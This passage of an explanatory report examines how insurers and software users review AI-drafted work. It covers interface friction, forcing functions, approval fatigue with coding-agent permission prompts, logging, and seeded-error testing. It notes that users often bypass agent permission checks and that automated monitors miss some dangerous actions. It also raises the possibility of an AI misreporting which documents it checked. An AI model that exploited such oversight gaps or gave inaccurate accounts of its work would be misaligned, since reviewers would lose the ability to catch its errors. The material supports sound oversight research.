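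Participants chose their own questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so a claims reviewer would probably check more often than they did. But the insurer can still avoid reassuring her about things she hasn't checked. The screen could show the sentence from the physiotherapist's note instead of a small number that links to it. It could also label the note "found" instead of "verified", and leave out green check marks that only repeat the AI's opinion. The next section examines a different kind of remedy, making her engage with the note before she can approve the draft.

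### When the panel becomes crowded

A full screen can make the important item harder to find. Participants in the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked the links, but many still felt overwhelmed by the amount of text and the number of panes. The researchers reduced the clutter by showing only the selected item's highlights, but one participant disliked this because they would forget to deselect the item and lose sight of the rest.

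*What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends putting less important details in expandable sections, adding a feature only if it is worth the extra complexity, and showing material in its natural form, so that an email looks like an email. This advice is based on one practitioner's experience, not measurements, but it fits the finding that irrelevant material nearby does the most damage.

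Collapsing a section adds a click, though, and in the copying experiments people looked less often when looking took even a fraction of a second longer. The insurer therefore has to decide what stays open. Under the lookup rule, that would be whatever is most likely to reveal a serious error. For rejections based on earlier treatment, it might be the note that names the body part and the clause that sets the exclusion period, with the rest of the record one click away. The insurer could revise this choice as it learns which documents have led reviewers to overturn drafts.

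### When the rule on the screen is out of date

Showing the rule beside the case makes it easier to read, but also easier to trust without checking. If the policy terms were copied into the review tool and the insurer has since changed them, every reviewer will check drafts against outdated wording. A reviewer who had to open the archive might have found the current terms, but with a copy on the screen she has little reason to look there. One outdated copy can therefore cause the same mistake in hundreds of claims.

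The tool should therefore retrieve the terms from the archive each time instead of keeping its own copy. It should also show the version number and the dates when that version applied, and warn the reviewer if it can't reach the archive.

The newest version isn't always the right one, however, because the policyholder may have bought her cover under older terms that still bind the insurer. To select the correct version, the software needs the date her cover began and any special conditions in her contract. If it gets one of these wrong, it will display a real clause that doesn't apply to her, much as the food-science system retrieved real facts about the wrong heart condition. Showing the reviewer the details used to select the clause would give them a chance to notice the mistake.

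### What the AI can include in the draft

An insurer can also make drafts easier to check by changing what it asks the AI to write. Below the letter, the AI could add a short note for the reviewer:

- *Deciding passage*: the physiotherapist's entry that describes the treatment, quoted word for word with its date.
- *Rule applied*: the exclusion clause, with its number and version.
- *Not checked*: correspondence with the policyholder.

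With this note, the reviewer could see that the entry names the other knee. She would also know that the AI had not looked at the letters.

The AI could get any of these lines wrong, so software should check them where it can. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears in the record. In the DeepMind experiments, for example, the interface guaranteed that quoted text came from the web page. It is harder for software to check whether the passage supports the decision, so the reviewer needs to judge that.

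It also helps to distinguish a search that found nothing from one that never took place. "No letters found" could mean that the AI searched the right archive, searched under the wrong name, or didn't search at all. Participants who tried the specification valued seeing what the agent had failed to find, and several wanted to know why. They also liked the list of assumptions, because it showed them where the agent had chosen among several options.

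AI companies have published related aims for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) says that the model may need to take active steps to let people oversee its work, because it works so quickly. It also says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, and about how confident it is. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks a confident wrong answer below a wrong answer that admits uncertainty, and below giving no answer. These documents describe intended behavior and aren't evidence of how reliably the models follow it.

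The review system can fill in the "not checked" line automatically by recording which documents the AI opened while preparing the draft and listing the rest, so an insurer need not depend on the AI's honesty. The list would not show whether the AI understood what it opened, but it would show the reviewer that the AI had not opened the correspondence.

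## When does added effort make review better?

Whether added effort helps a reviewer depends largely on which step it slows down. So far, it has mostly done harm. Students in the copying experiments looked at the pattern less often when it took longer to appear, and clinicians searched the prescription database less when they had to log in to a separate website. But when some psychologists added delays on purpose, people remembered more or solved problems in fewer moves. Other researchers have slowed down people who get advice from an AI so that they think before accepting it.

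### Remembering more after an interruption

Morgan and colleagues tested whether making information harder to access could stop people from losing their place when interrupted. The soft constraints hypothesis predicts that a delay makes people memorize more, so they should remember more when they return to the task. In three experiments, 48, 144 and 108 students copied patterns of ten colored blocks. One group could always see the pattern, a second had to move the mouse to uncover it, and a third had to move the mouse and then wait one second in the first experiment or 2.5 seconds in the others.

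In the first experiment, a surprise test showed that students remembered more of the pattern with each increase in effort. In the second, the researchers interrupted some students with ten seconds of mental arithmetic on 5, 15 or 25 of the 30 patterns. The table gives the results for students interrupted on 15 patterns, but the times and misplaced blocks come from patterns without an interruption.

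| | Always visible | Mouse movement | Mouse movement and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed without looking at the pattern again | Not measured | 2% | 53% |
| Blocks recalled in a surprise test (out of 10) | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Time per pattern | 25 seconds | 35 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Misplaced blocks per pattern | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Students who had to wait could often carry on from memory, but they took more than twice as long as those who could always see the pattern. They also misplaced far more blocks, though the number was unusually high in this group. At other interruption rates, students who had to wait misplaced 0.7 to 1.2 blocks per pattern, still more than those who could always see it.

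The benefit was smaller for students interrupted on 25 of the 30 patterns, who resumed without looking only 26% of the time. Morgan and colleagues suggest that memorizing so much was no longer worthwhile, because an interruption roughly doubled how long students had to keep the blocks in memory, from 9 seconds to 19.

In the third experiment, the pattern stayed hidden after the interruption, so all students had to continue from memory. Interruptions significantly reduced the number of blocks placed correctly by the two groups with easier access, but not by the group with the delay.

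Morgan and colleagues suggest delaying only information that people need to remember for a long time, rather than slowing the whole interface. They doubt that any delay is justified where speed matters.

### Planning when the goal is hidden

In the copying task, students who remembered more still finished later. In *Paying the price works* (2013), Morgan and Patrick looked for a task where a delay would improve the work itself. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes on three pegs. Players move one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, until the disks match a goal arrangement. With four disks, each problem took at least 15 moves.

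In the first experiment, 36 students solved these problems with the same three levels of access to the goal. The group with the hardest access again had to move the mouse and wait 2.5 seconds.

| | Always visible | Mouse movement | Mouse movement and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average moves per problem | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Problems solved in the minimum 15 moves | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| Average time per problem | 53 seconds | 56 seconds | 49 seconds |

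The group with the delay looked at the goal about half as often as the mouse-movement group and was the only group whose solutions improved over the session. The groups' times did not differ significantly, so better planning seems to have made up for the delay.

In a second experiment with 54 students, the high-effort group also needed fewer moves after a ten-second interruption than the group that could always see the goal. *Exploiting the soft constraints hypothesis to mitigate interruption effects* (Patrick, Morgan and Smy, 2011) found the same after 13-second interruptions.

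The benefit depends on the task. Morgan and Patrick cite a 2011 study by Waldron, Patrick and Duggan in which the goal was a more complicated pattern of blocks. The delay made people plan more before acting, but it did not reduce the number of moves they needed. Four disks are easy to remember, which may have left students more capacity to plan.

*Designing interfaces to encourage more intensive and effective cognitive processing* (Patrick, Morgan and colleagues, 2014) proposes deliberately delaying some critical information by one or two seconds. An insurer should be cautious about delaying information in the medical record this way.

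### Why a delay is riskier for a reviewer

A delay could change how often the students looked at the pattern or goal, but they still had to look at it to finish. If they said a pattern was complete when it wasn't, they had to keep working until it was right, and the Tower of Hanoi problems ended only when the disks matched the goal.

The claims reviewer, by contrast, can approve the letter about the knee without opening the medical record. A delay might make her study the record more carefully if she opens it, but it also gives her a reason to skip it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved reviewing someone else's work. It would explain why delays sometimes improve performance in puzzles while separate logins reduce lookups in clinics.

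An experiment with 72 students gives a closer comparison, because the researchers varied the effort of looking and the effort of acting separately. In *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006), students slid colored blocks around a grid until they matched a target pattern. The target was always visible, appeared after a mouse movement, or appeared after a mouse movement and a 2.5-second delay. Some students moved blocks by pressing an arrow key, and others typed a command such as "move_left_", which took about 2.5 seconds longer.

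| | Looks at the target | Moves per puzzle | Times a student wrongly declared a puzzle finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target always visible | 49.4 | 38.0 | 0.06 |
| Mouse movement to see target | 21.2 | 40.2 | 0.13 |
| Mouse movement and delay to see target | 5.3 | 42.4 | 0.19 |
| Arrow key to move a block | 19.1 | 44.6 | 0.16 |
| Typed command to move a block | 28.9 | 35.8 | 0.09 |

When looking took more effort, students on average looked less per puzzle and more often declared a puzzle finished when it wasn't. That mistake is the closest equivalent to approving a wrong draft. When moving took more effort, they looked more, planned better and made the mistake less often.

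A laborious "approve" button may not have the same effect. Checking first saved the students work because they had to type more commands to correct a bad move, whereas a reviewer who approves a bad letter usually has no more work to do on it.

Typing commands also did not significantly increase looking when the target took longest to see. Waldron and colleagues think the measure had probably reached its limit. If the same pattern holds in review, an insurer that wants reviewers to think harder before approving may first need to speed up the record system.

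### Making people think before they accept

Medicine has long used checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty diagnoses. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*, meaning design steps that make people think before they can go ahead. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted them to AI advice and tested three designs:

- *Judging first*: people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
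- *Waiting*: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- *Asking*: people saw the suggestion and its explanation only if they clicked a button.

The researchers analyzed results from 199 online participants. Each saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

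| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but participants still accepted almost half of the wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they also did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer making people wait over letting them ask for the AI's suggestion.

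The forcing designs also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. This rough estimate suggests that some participants rejected good suggestions, or never asked for them, and chose badly themselves. An insurer would have to weigh these new mistakes against the errors that reviewers caught.

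Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) and liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust were not significant. The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got the complete answer, including the replacement ingredient, more often with a forcing design (11% compared with 2%). Other people did not improve significantly on this measure, but both groups got better at choosing which ingredient to remove.

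These participants had the photograph in front of them, so the forcing designs made them think about evidence they could already see. In the knee claim, a reviewer who waited 30 seconds without opening the medical record would not learn that the physiotherapy was for the other knee. The wait would also add 20 minutes to a day of forty claims. But if she could read the record during the wait, the lookup would take little or no extra time.

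Deciding the claim before seeing the draft would go further, because she would have to open the file. It would also use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so the insurer could limit it to a random sample of claims or to those where a mistake would be especially serious.

A forcing function can also direct attention to something specific. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested short questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. In an experiment with 214 people, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group had no questions.

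Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. But in separate sessions, 12 people who tried both kinds of question found the "what if" question more helpful, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide to which questions work. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds may be ineffective or harmful.

For the knee claim, the insurer could ask the reviewer, "What must be true for this rejection to be correct?" She might answer that the treatment was for the same knee and that nobody had promised to cover the operation. She would then know to check the record and the letters, though she would still have to open them.

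### Prompts that people stop reading

Many systems add effort to approval with a simpler device, the confirmation box. People tend to respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. After a hundred confirmation boxes for harmless actions, a user may click "yes" on the next one without considering whether to approve the action.

Many coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off. People may still want the prompts in principle. The paper cites an earlier study in which participants could set standing rules for an agent and chose "ask" for most of them.

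Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue". People may be approving by reflex, but these rates don't prove it, because most commands are probably safe.

A careful user can have a higher approval rate than a careless one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful user who rejects exactly those ten approves 99% of commands. A careless user who rejects 30 at random approves 97%, but on average catches only 0.3 of the ten.

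The rate also leaves out actions that never trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

A better measure is whether people notice a known dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after at least 50 prompts.

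Habituation could explain the decline, but so could fatigue, and testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

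In its engineering article, Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions, drawn mostly from employees' real sessions. The company says the check is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Many may have done so because they wanted a different approach, not because they found something dangerous, so this is not an error-detection rate. But it suggests that people engage more with an occasional decision about the whole task than with a stream of small ones.

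The content of the prompts is part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the script could contain anything. The user has to open the file to judge the command because the prompt, like the insurer's review screen, doesn't show the evidence needed for the decision.

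That paper analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt shown to users contained too little information (some reports involved both). Because the paper analyzed only reports of problems, these counts don't show how often review fails.

One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent can act without permission, cut Claude Code prompts by 84%. Users then have more time for each prompt, but they still need to be able to see what the command would do.

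### Effort on finding, accepting and rejecting

The lookup rule helps to explain why a confirmation box does so little. Let *A* be the extra time it takes to accept a draft and *R* the extra time it takes to reject one, including any correction. If the reviewer approves without checking, she spends *A*. If she checks and finds nothing wrong, she still spends *A*. She avoids it only when she finds an error, and then she spends *R* instead. A lookup is worthwhile for her when

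p × d × (L + A − R) > c

The table applies this to the policy check, using the earlier figures for a reviewer who bears 5 minutes of the loss and has a direct link to the terms.

| Added effort | Break-even chance of error |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| 22 seconds to find the policy terms | 17% |
| One-second confirmation before accepting | 8.9% |
| Two-minute explanation for accepting | 6.3% |
| Two-minute explanation for rejecting | 15% |

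In this example, the effort of finding the policy terms discourages checking more than other kinds of effort do. The results from the Minnesota clinics and the sliding puzzle are consistent with this. Delays improved memory or planning only in tasks that people could not finish without the information.

A one-second confirmation hardly changes the calculation, so it can help only if it makes the reviewer stop and think. The testers' results suggest this effect is weak when prompts are frequent. Forcing designs work better, but they take more time and may lead people to reject good suggestions. Requiring a long explanation for accepting a draft gives the reviewer more reason to check it, but she could avoid writing the explanation by rejecting the draft unread.

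Making rejection take more effort had no comparable benefit in these studies. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, having to correct flagged errors made people accept more wrong suggestions. The Home Office tool requires an explanation only for rejections, which could create a similar incentive.

The insurer could also require the reviewer to select the line in the medical record that names the treated knee before she approves or rejects the knee claim. This would make her task more like the puzzles, which people could not finish without the information. None of these studies tested this requirement, and it would work only if the record opened quickly and the AI had not already highlighted a line for her to click. Reviewers might also find a way around it, as nurses did when they scanned copies of patients' wristbands.

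## How can friction and shortcuts be measured?

An insurer can estimate friction before building anything by adding up the small actions a lookup requires. Shortcuts are harder to measure because a reviewer who skips a check clicks the same "approve" button as one who makes it.

### Estimating how long a lookup takes

Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell proposed the *Keystroke-Level Model* in 1980. It predicts how long a practiced user takes to do a routine computer task without mistakes. As MacKenzie (2003) explains in *Motor Behaviour Models for Human-Computer Interaction*, the prediction is a sum of times for simple actions. Without the model's term for drawing, which a lookup doesn't need, it is

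T = t_K + t_P + t_H + t_M + t_R

DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* gives these standard times:

| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| K: press a key or mouse button | 0.2 seconds |
| P: point at something with the mouse | 1.1 seconds |
| H: move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 seconds |
| M: prepare mentally for the next step | 1.35 seconds |
| R: wait for the computer | Depends on the system |

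Mental preparation means a brief pause, for example to remember a file name or find a button. It does not include harder thinking, such as deciding whether two knee injuries are the same condition.

Suppose the reviewer has to find the exclusion clause in the policy archive. Pointing and clicking together take 1.3 seconds.

| Step | M | Point and click | H | K | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
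| Decide to check, open the archive, confirm the saved login | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 s | 6.95 s |
| Select the search box, type an eight-digit policy number, press Enter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 s | 7.85 s |
| Find the policy in the results and open it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 s | 5.05 s |
| Open the list of versions and choose the right one | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 s | 3.95 s |
| Find the exclusions section and open it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 s | 2.65 s |
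| Whole lookup | 5 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 s | 26.45 s |

With a side panel, she needs one mental preparation, one point-and-click and one second of waiting, for a total of 3.65 seconds. These are the 26 and 4 seconds used in the earlier calculations.

If three reviewers each handle forty claims a day and make three lookups per claim, the team makes 360 lookups a day. Saving 22 seconds on each would free 2.2 hours a day, or 44 minutes per reviewer. This assumes every lookup takes as long as the one in the policy archive, but lookups in the medical record may take longer.

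The standard times are averages, and Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends different values of 0.28 seconds for a key press and 1.2 seconds for mental preparation. With his figures, the archive lookup still takes 26.4 seconds, because the two changes almost cancel out. The model's typical error is about 21%, so the real time could easily be 21 or 32 seconds, either of which would be several times as long as the side panel takes.

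Kieras says the hardest part is deciding how many mental preparations to include. He advises applying the same rules to every design, because consistency matters more than getting each number exactly right.

Designers can also use the model to find apparent improvements that are actually slower. Kieras considers adding a "delete" command to a menu so that users don't have to drag a file to the trash can. The physical actions alone take 4.8 seconds with the menu and 3.5 seconds with dragging. The menu is faster only when another window covers the trash can. Similarly, an insurer's new side panel could slow reviewers down if they had to go through two menus to open it.

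### What the estimate leaves out

The Keystroke-Level Model assumes that the reviewer knows where everything is and makes no errors. It leaves out the time she spends getting lost, correcting a mistyped policy number or finding her place again after a phone call. It also leaves out the time she spends reading the clause and comparing it with the draft, which is often most of the verification time.

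New employees need a separate time estimate. Kieras's times give about 6 seconds for an experienced user to drag a file to the trash and about 12 for a new user, who stops to check the result of each step. Experienced users skip these checks and sometimes make errors as a result, so an estimate for them may already assume a small shortcut.

Most importantly, the model predicts how long a lookup takes but not whether the reviewer will do one. The insurer has to observe reviewers to find that out.

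### Evidence in the logs

Review software can record when a reviewer opens a case, which documents she opens and when she gives her verdict. The most direct measure is the *lookup rate*, the share of reviews in which she opened the material needed for the check. The insurer should calculate it separately for the medical record, the letters and the policy terms. In cases that need both the terms and the record, a combined rate could show that a reviewer made half of the necessary lookups without showing that she never opened the record.

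A low rate of opening records doesn't prove neglect, because a reviewer may still have the policy terms open from an earlier claim, or a colleague may have read her the relevant letter over the phone. A reviewer can also open a record and close it at once, so the log should show how long it stayed open and whether she reached the relevant page.

The insurer can also compare the time spent on a case with the shortest time a full check could take. Suppose the draft and the relevant passages contain 600 words. At a brisk 400 words a minute, reading them takes 90 seconds. Three lookups in separate systems add about 78 seconds, so a full check takes at least 168 seconds. With a side panel, the minimum is about 102 seconds. A two-minute review could be complete with the panel but not with separate systems, so an insurer that changes its interface should recalculate the minimum.

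A review shorter than the minimum may still be sound. The reviewer may have read the file the day before, or found a serious error in the first line and rejected the draft. A long review isn't proof of care either, since the reviewer may have left the case open during lunch.

Batch approvals appear in the log as many verdicts given within seconds of each other. The reviewer may have approved the drafts without reading them, as former Cigna doctors said they did with denials, or she may have checked each claim in the morning and approved the drafts together in the afternoon. Records of when she opened the documents help distinguish the two.

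Finally, software can compare a reviewer's written reasons with the AI's draft to find repeated wording. Copying is harmless if the wording is accurate, and an insurer may require standard phrases. A more useful sign of checking is that the reasons include a detail from the source that is missing from the draft, such as which knee was treated.

Managers should use these patterns to decide which reviews to examine more closely, not as proof that someone failed to check. The patterns also don't show whether a skipped check let an error through. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI for research record whether a human reviewed each AI output, what kind of review it was, and any defects found later. They would report how serious the defects were and how long they took to find.

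An insurer could keep the same record for its letters, but the record would include only the errors that somebody eventually found, and many patients never appeal. A second person would find more errors by fully checking a random sample. But if errors are rare, even a large sample contains few. In Jarmak's example, 100 items contain only two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

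### Seeded errors in airport baggage screening

A *seeded error* is a known error placed among the items under review. Because the organization knows the right answer, it can count how many of these errors reviewers catch without waiting for real ones.

Airports have long done this with *threat image projection*. While a security officer inspects X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into one of them. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer inspects the original image again without it.

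*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system projected a threat onto 2.9% of the images. The researchers wanted to know how many projections it takes to measure an officer's performance and whether the results predict how well officers find real items.

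They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in officers' scores that comes from real differences between them instead of chance. Reliability rises with the number of projections according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of a test and *r_k* is its reliability when it is *k* times as long. The table shows the average number of projections needed per officer.

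| Reliability | Suitable for | Projections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect an individual, at a minimum | 214 |
| 0.9 | Decisions that affect an individual, ideally | 481 |

If an insurer seeded errors into 3% of the forty claims each reviewer handles a day, each reviewer would see about six seeded errors a week and would take around five months to reach 125. The numbers would differ for claims reviewers, but an insurer should probably be slow to judge an individual by a month of results.

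To test whether projections predict real performance, Buser and colleagues compared officers' results on them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose detection rate for projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a covert item, so projections do help to identify better officers. However, officers caught 79% of covert items, a smaller share than they caught of projections, so an officer's detection rate for projections probably overstates their rate for real threats.

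### Making seeded errors realistic

A projected bomb can look artificial, for example when it lies at an odd angle among neatly arranged belongings. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 officers inspect images from a real airport. About one in six projections looked artificial. Poorly aligned items were easier to detect, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without them, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%.

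The effect was larger in the experiment where Lijo planted wrong figures in financial briefs. One kind of error replaced a company's figure with another company's, so the same number appeared twice. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors when it could make one to nine lookups, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Similarly, a reviewer can spot a seeded error about the knee from the draft alone if one sentence has "left" and the next has "right".

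People may also learn to recognize errors they have seen before. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average detection rate rose over the four years. The officers may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data. As more officers scored close to the maximum, it became harder to distinguish their performance. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images as the average approaches 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends a large collection of images that represents the items officers are supposed to find.

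For the insurer, this means seeding drafts with errors that each of the three lookups could reveal. A draft could name the wrong knee, ignore an earlier promise or apply a twelve-month exclusion instead of a six-month one. If the reviewer misses an error and the log shows that she never opened the document that would have revealed it, the failure was data-limited. If she opened it and still missed the error, faster access probably wouldn't have helped.

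Tests that plant errors for reviewers to find should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. The pattern may differ for people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and false statements.

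Some organizations have an AI check the work before a person does. For AI companies that do this, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of deliberately planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. An insurer using the same arrangement should also record which flaws its reviewers catch on their own, since a good AI check could hide poor human review.

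The insurer must make sure no seeded letter reaches a patient, for instance by having the software block its release whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that errors are seeded, as the airport officers did, but not which drafts contain them.

Seeding can change how people review. Airports use projections partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, so seeding may raise the detection rate. Projections can also create false confidence, because an officer may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. Airports therefore still need covert tests, and an insurer still needs to check a sample of ordinary letters.

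### Uncertainty and wrong rejections

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80%. The true detection rate could be higher or lower because 60 is a small sample. One common way to calculate a 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 68% to 88%. If the rate was 75% last quarter, the insurer can't conclude that its reviewers have improved. With 240 of 300 caught, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 84%. These intervals treat each error as independent, so they are too narrow if a few reviewers account for most of the misses.

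The detection rate is also an incomplete measure, because a reviewer could catch every seeded error by rejecting every draft. The test therefore also needs drafts that someone has confirmed are correct. Suppose two reviewers each see 60 wrong drafts and 60 correct ones, and that 2% of drafts in normal work are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts caught in the test | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
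| Correct drafts rejected in the test | 3 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Errors caught in 1,000 normal drafts | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct drafts rejected in 1,000 normal drafts | 49 of 980 | 392 of 980 |

Reviewer B would catch two more errors but reject 343 more correct drafts. Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell right from wrong items (sensitivity) from a general tendency to reject (response bias). A standard measure of sensitivity is

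d′ = z(detection rate) − z(wrong rejection rate)

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. It is about 2.5 for Reviewer A and 1.5 for Reviewer B, so B catches more errors only by being readier to reject.

Buser and colleagues could not calculate the false alarm rate for airport officers. The system recorded only the total number of bags rejected without a projection, and many of those contained prohibited items such as oversized bottles of liquid. Litvak did not measure false alarms either.

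### A test that isolates friction

To find out whether friction causes reviewers to miss errors, the insurer needs to vary only how easily they can reach the documents. It could randomly assign reviewers to use either separate systems or a side panel. Both groups would review the same drafts, some with seeded errors and some confirmed correct, with the same documents and time limit. The panel should show the documents without highlights, summaries or alerts. Otherwise, any improvement might come from these additions instead of easier access, a problem with the opioid trial in Minnesota.

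The insurer could instead randomly assign cases to the two interfaces, so that each reviewer uses both. It could then compare each reviewer's results across the interfaces, which requires fewer reviewers. However, habits from one interface may carry over to the other, as they did in the block-copying experiment where the delay ended. Assigning each reviewer to only one interface avoids this but makes it more likely that one group will have better reviewers by chance.

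The insurer should compare the two groups' lookups, escapes, wrong rejections and time per case, including corrections.

Lijo recommends that someone audit the finished work from both groups without knowing which group produced it. The audit matters because a reviewer can add a new error while correcting an old one.

The combination of results is more informative than any one of them.

| Result with the side panel | Likely explanation |
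|---|---|
| More lookups and fewer escapes | Friction had led reviewers to skip useful checks |
| More lookups but just as many escapes | Reviewers opened the documents but didn't read or understand them |
| As many lookups but fewer escapes | Finding the documents had taken attention away from judging them |
| Fewer escapes but more wrong rejections | Reviewers may simply have become more suspicious |

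Even with an equal time limit, reviewers using the panel have more time to read. A third group could use separate systems with an extra 66 seconds per claim, roughly the time that three direct lookups save. If this group did as well as the panel group, lack of time would explain most of the difference. If it still made fewer lookups, reviewers would probably be avoiding the effort.

The insurer would need about 290 seeded errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of errors caught, even if every result were independent. The results aren't independent, because one careless reviewer can miss many errors. Lijo simulated studies with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time, while a method that accounted for differences between workers reached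 95%. An insurer with three reviewers can't run this test well by assigning reviewers to groups, so it would have to assign cases instead and interpret the results cautiously.

### Why speed, satisfaction and agreement are not enough

It would be cheaper to measure only how fast reviewers work, but the quickest way to finish a review is to check nothing. Lijo suggests considering speed and errors together by calculating the cost of an error at which the time saved is no longer worthwhile:

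break-even cost = minutes saved per case / increase in the share of cases with an error

Suppose the side panel saves 1.1 minutes per claim, but the share of letters sent with an error rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, perhaps because the panel shows an outdated policy. The panel breaks even if each error counts as a loss of 1.1 / 0.002 = 550 minutes. If the insurer counts each error as a loss of 600 minutes, the panel does more harm than good.

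Asking reviewers how satisfied they are helps identify what annoys them, but people can misjudge their own performance. Lijo cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. Their estimates of the tools' effect on their speed were off by about 40 percentage points. Reviewers might likewise enjoy the side panel and feel more thorough while missing just as many errors.

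Agreement with the AI has the same weakness as approval rates for permission prompts. Jarmak points out that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, whether or not the work is any good. In another of her examples, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90, but they would agree on 82 by chance. The insurer therefore needs to include drafts it knows are wrong among those its claims reviewers check.
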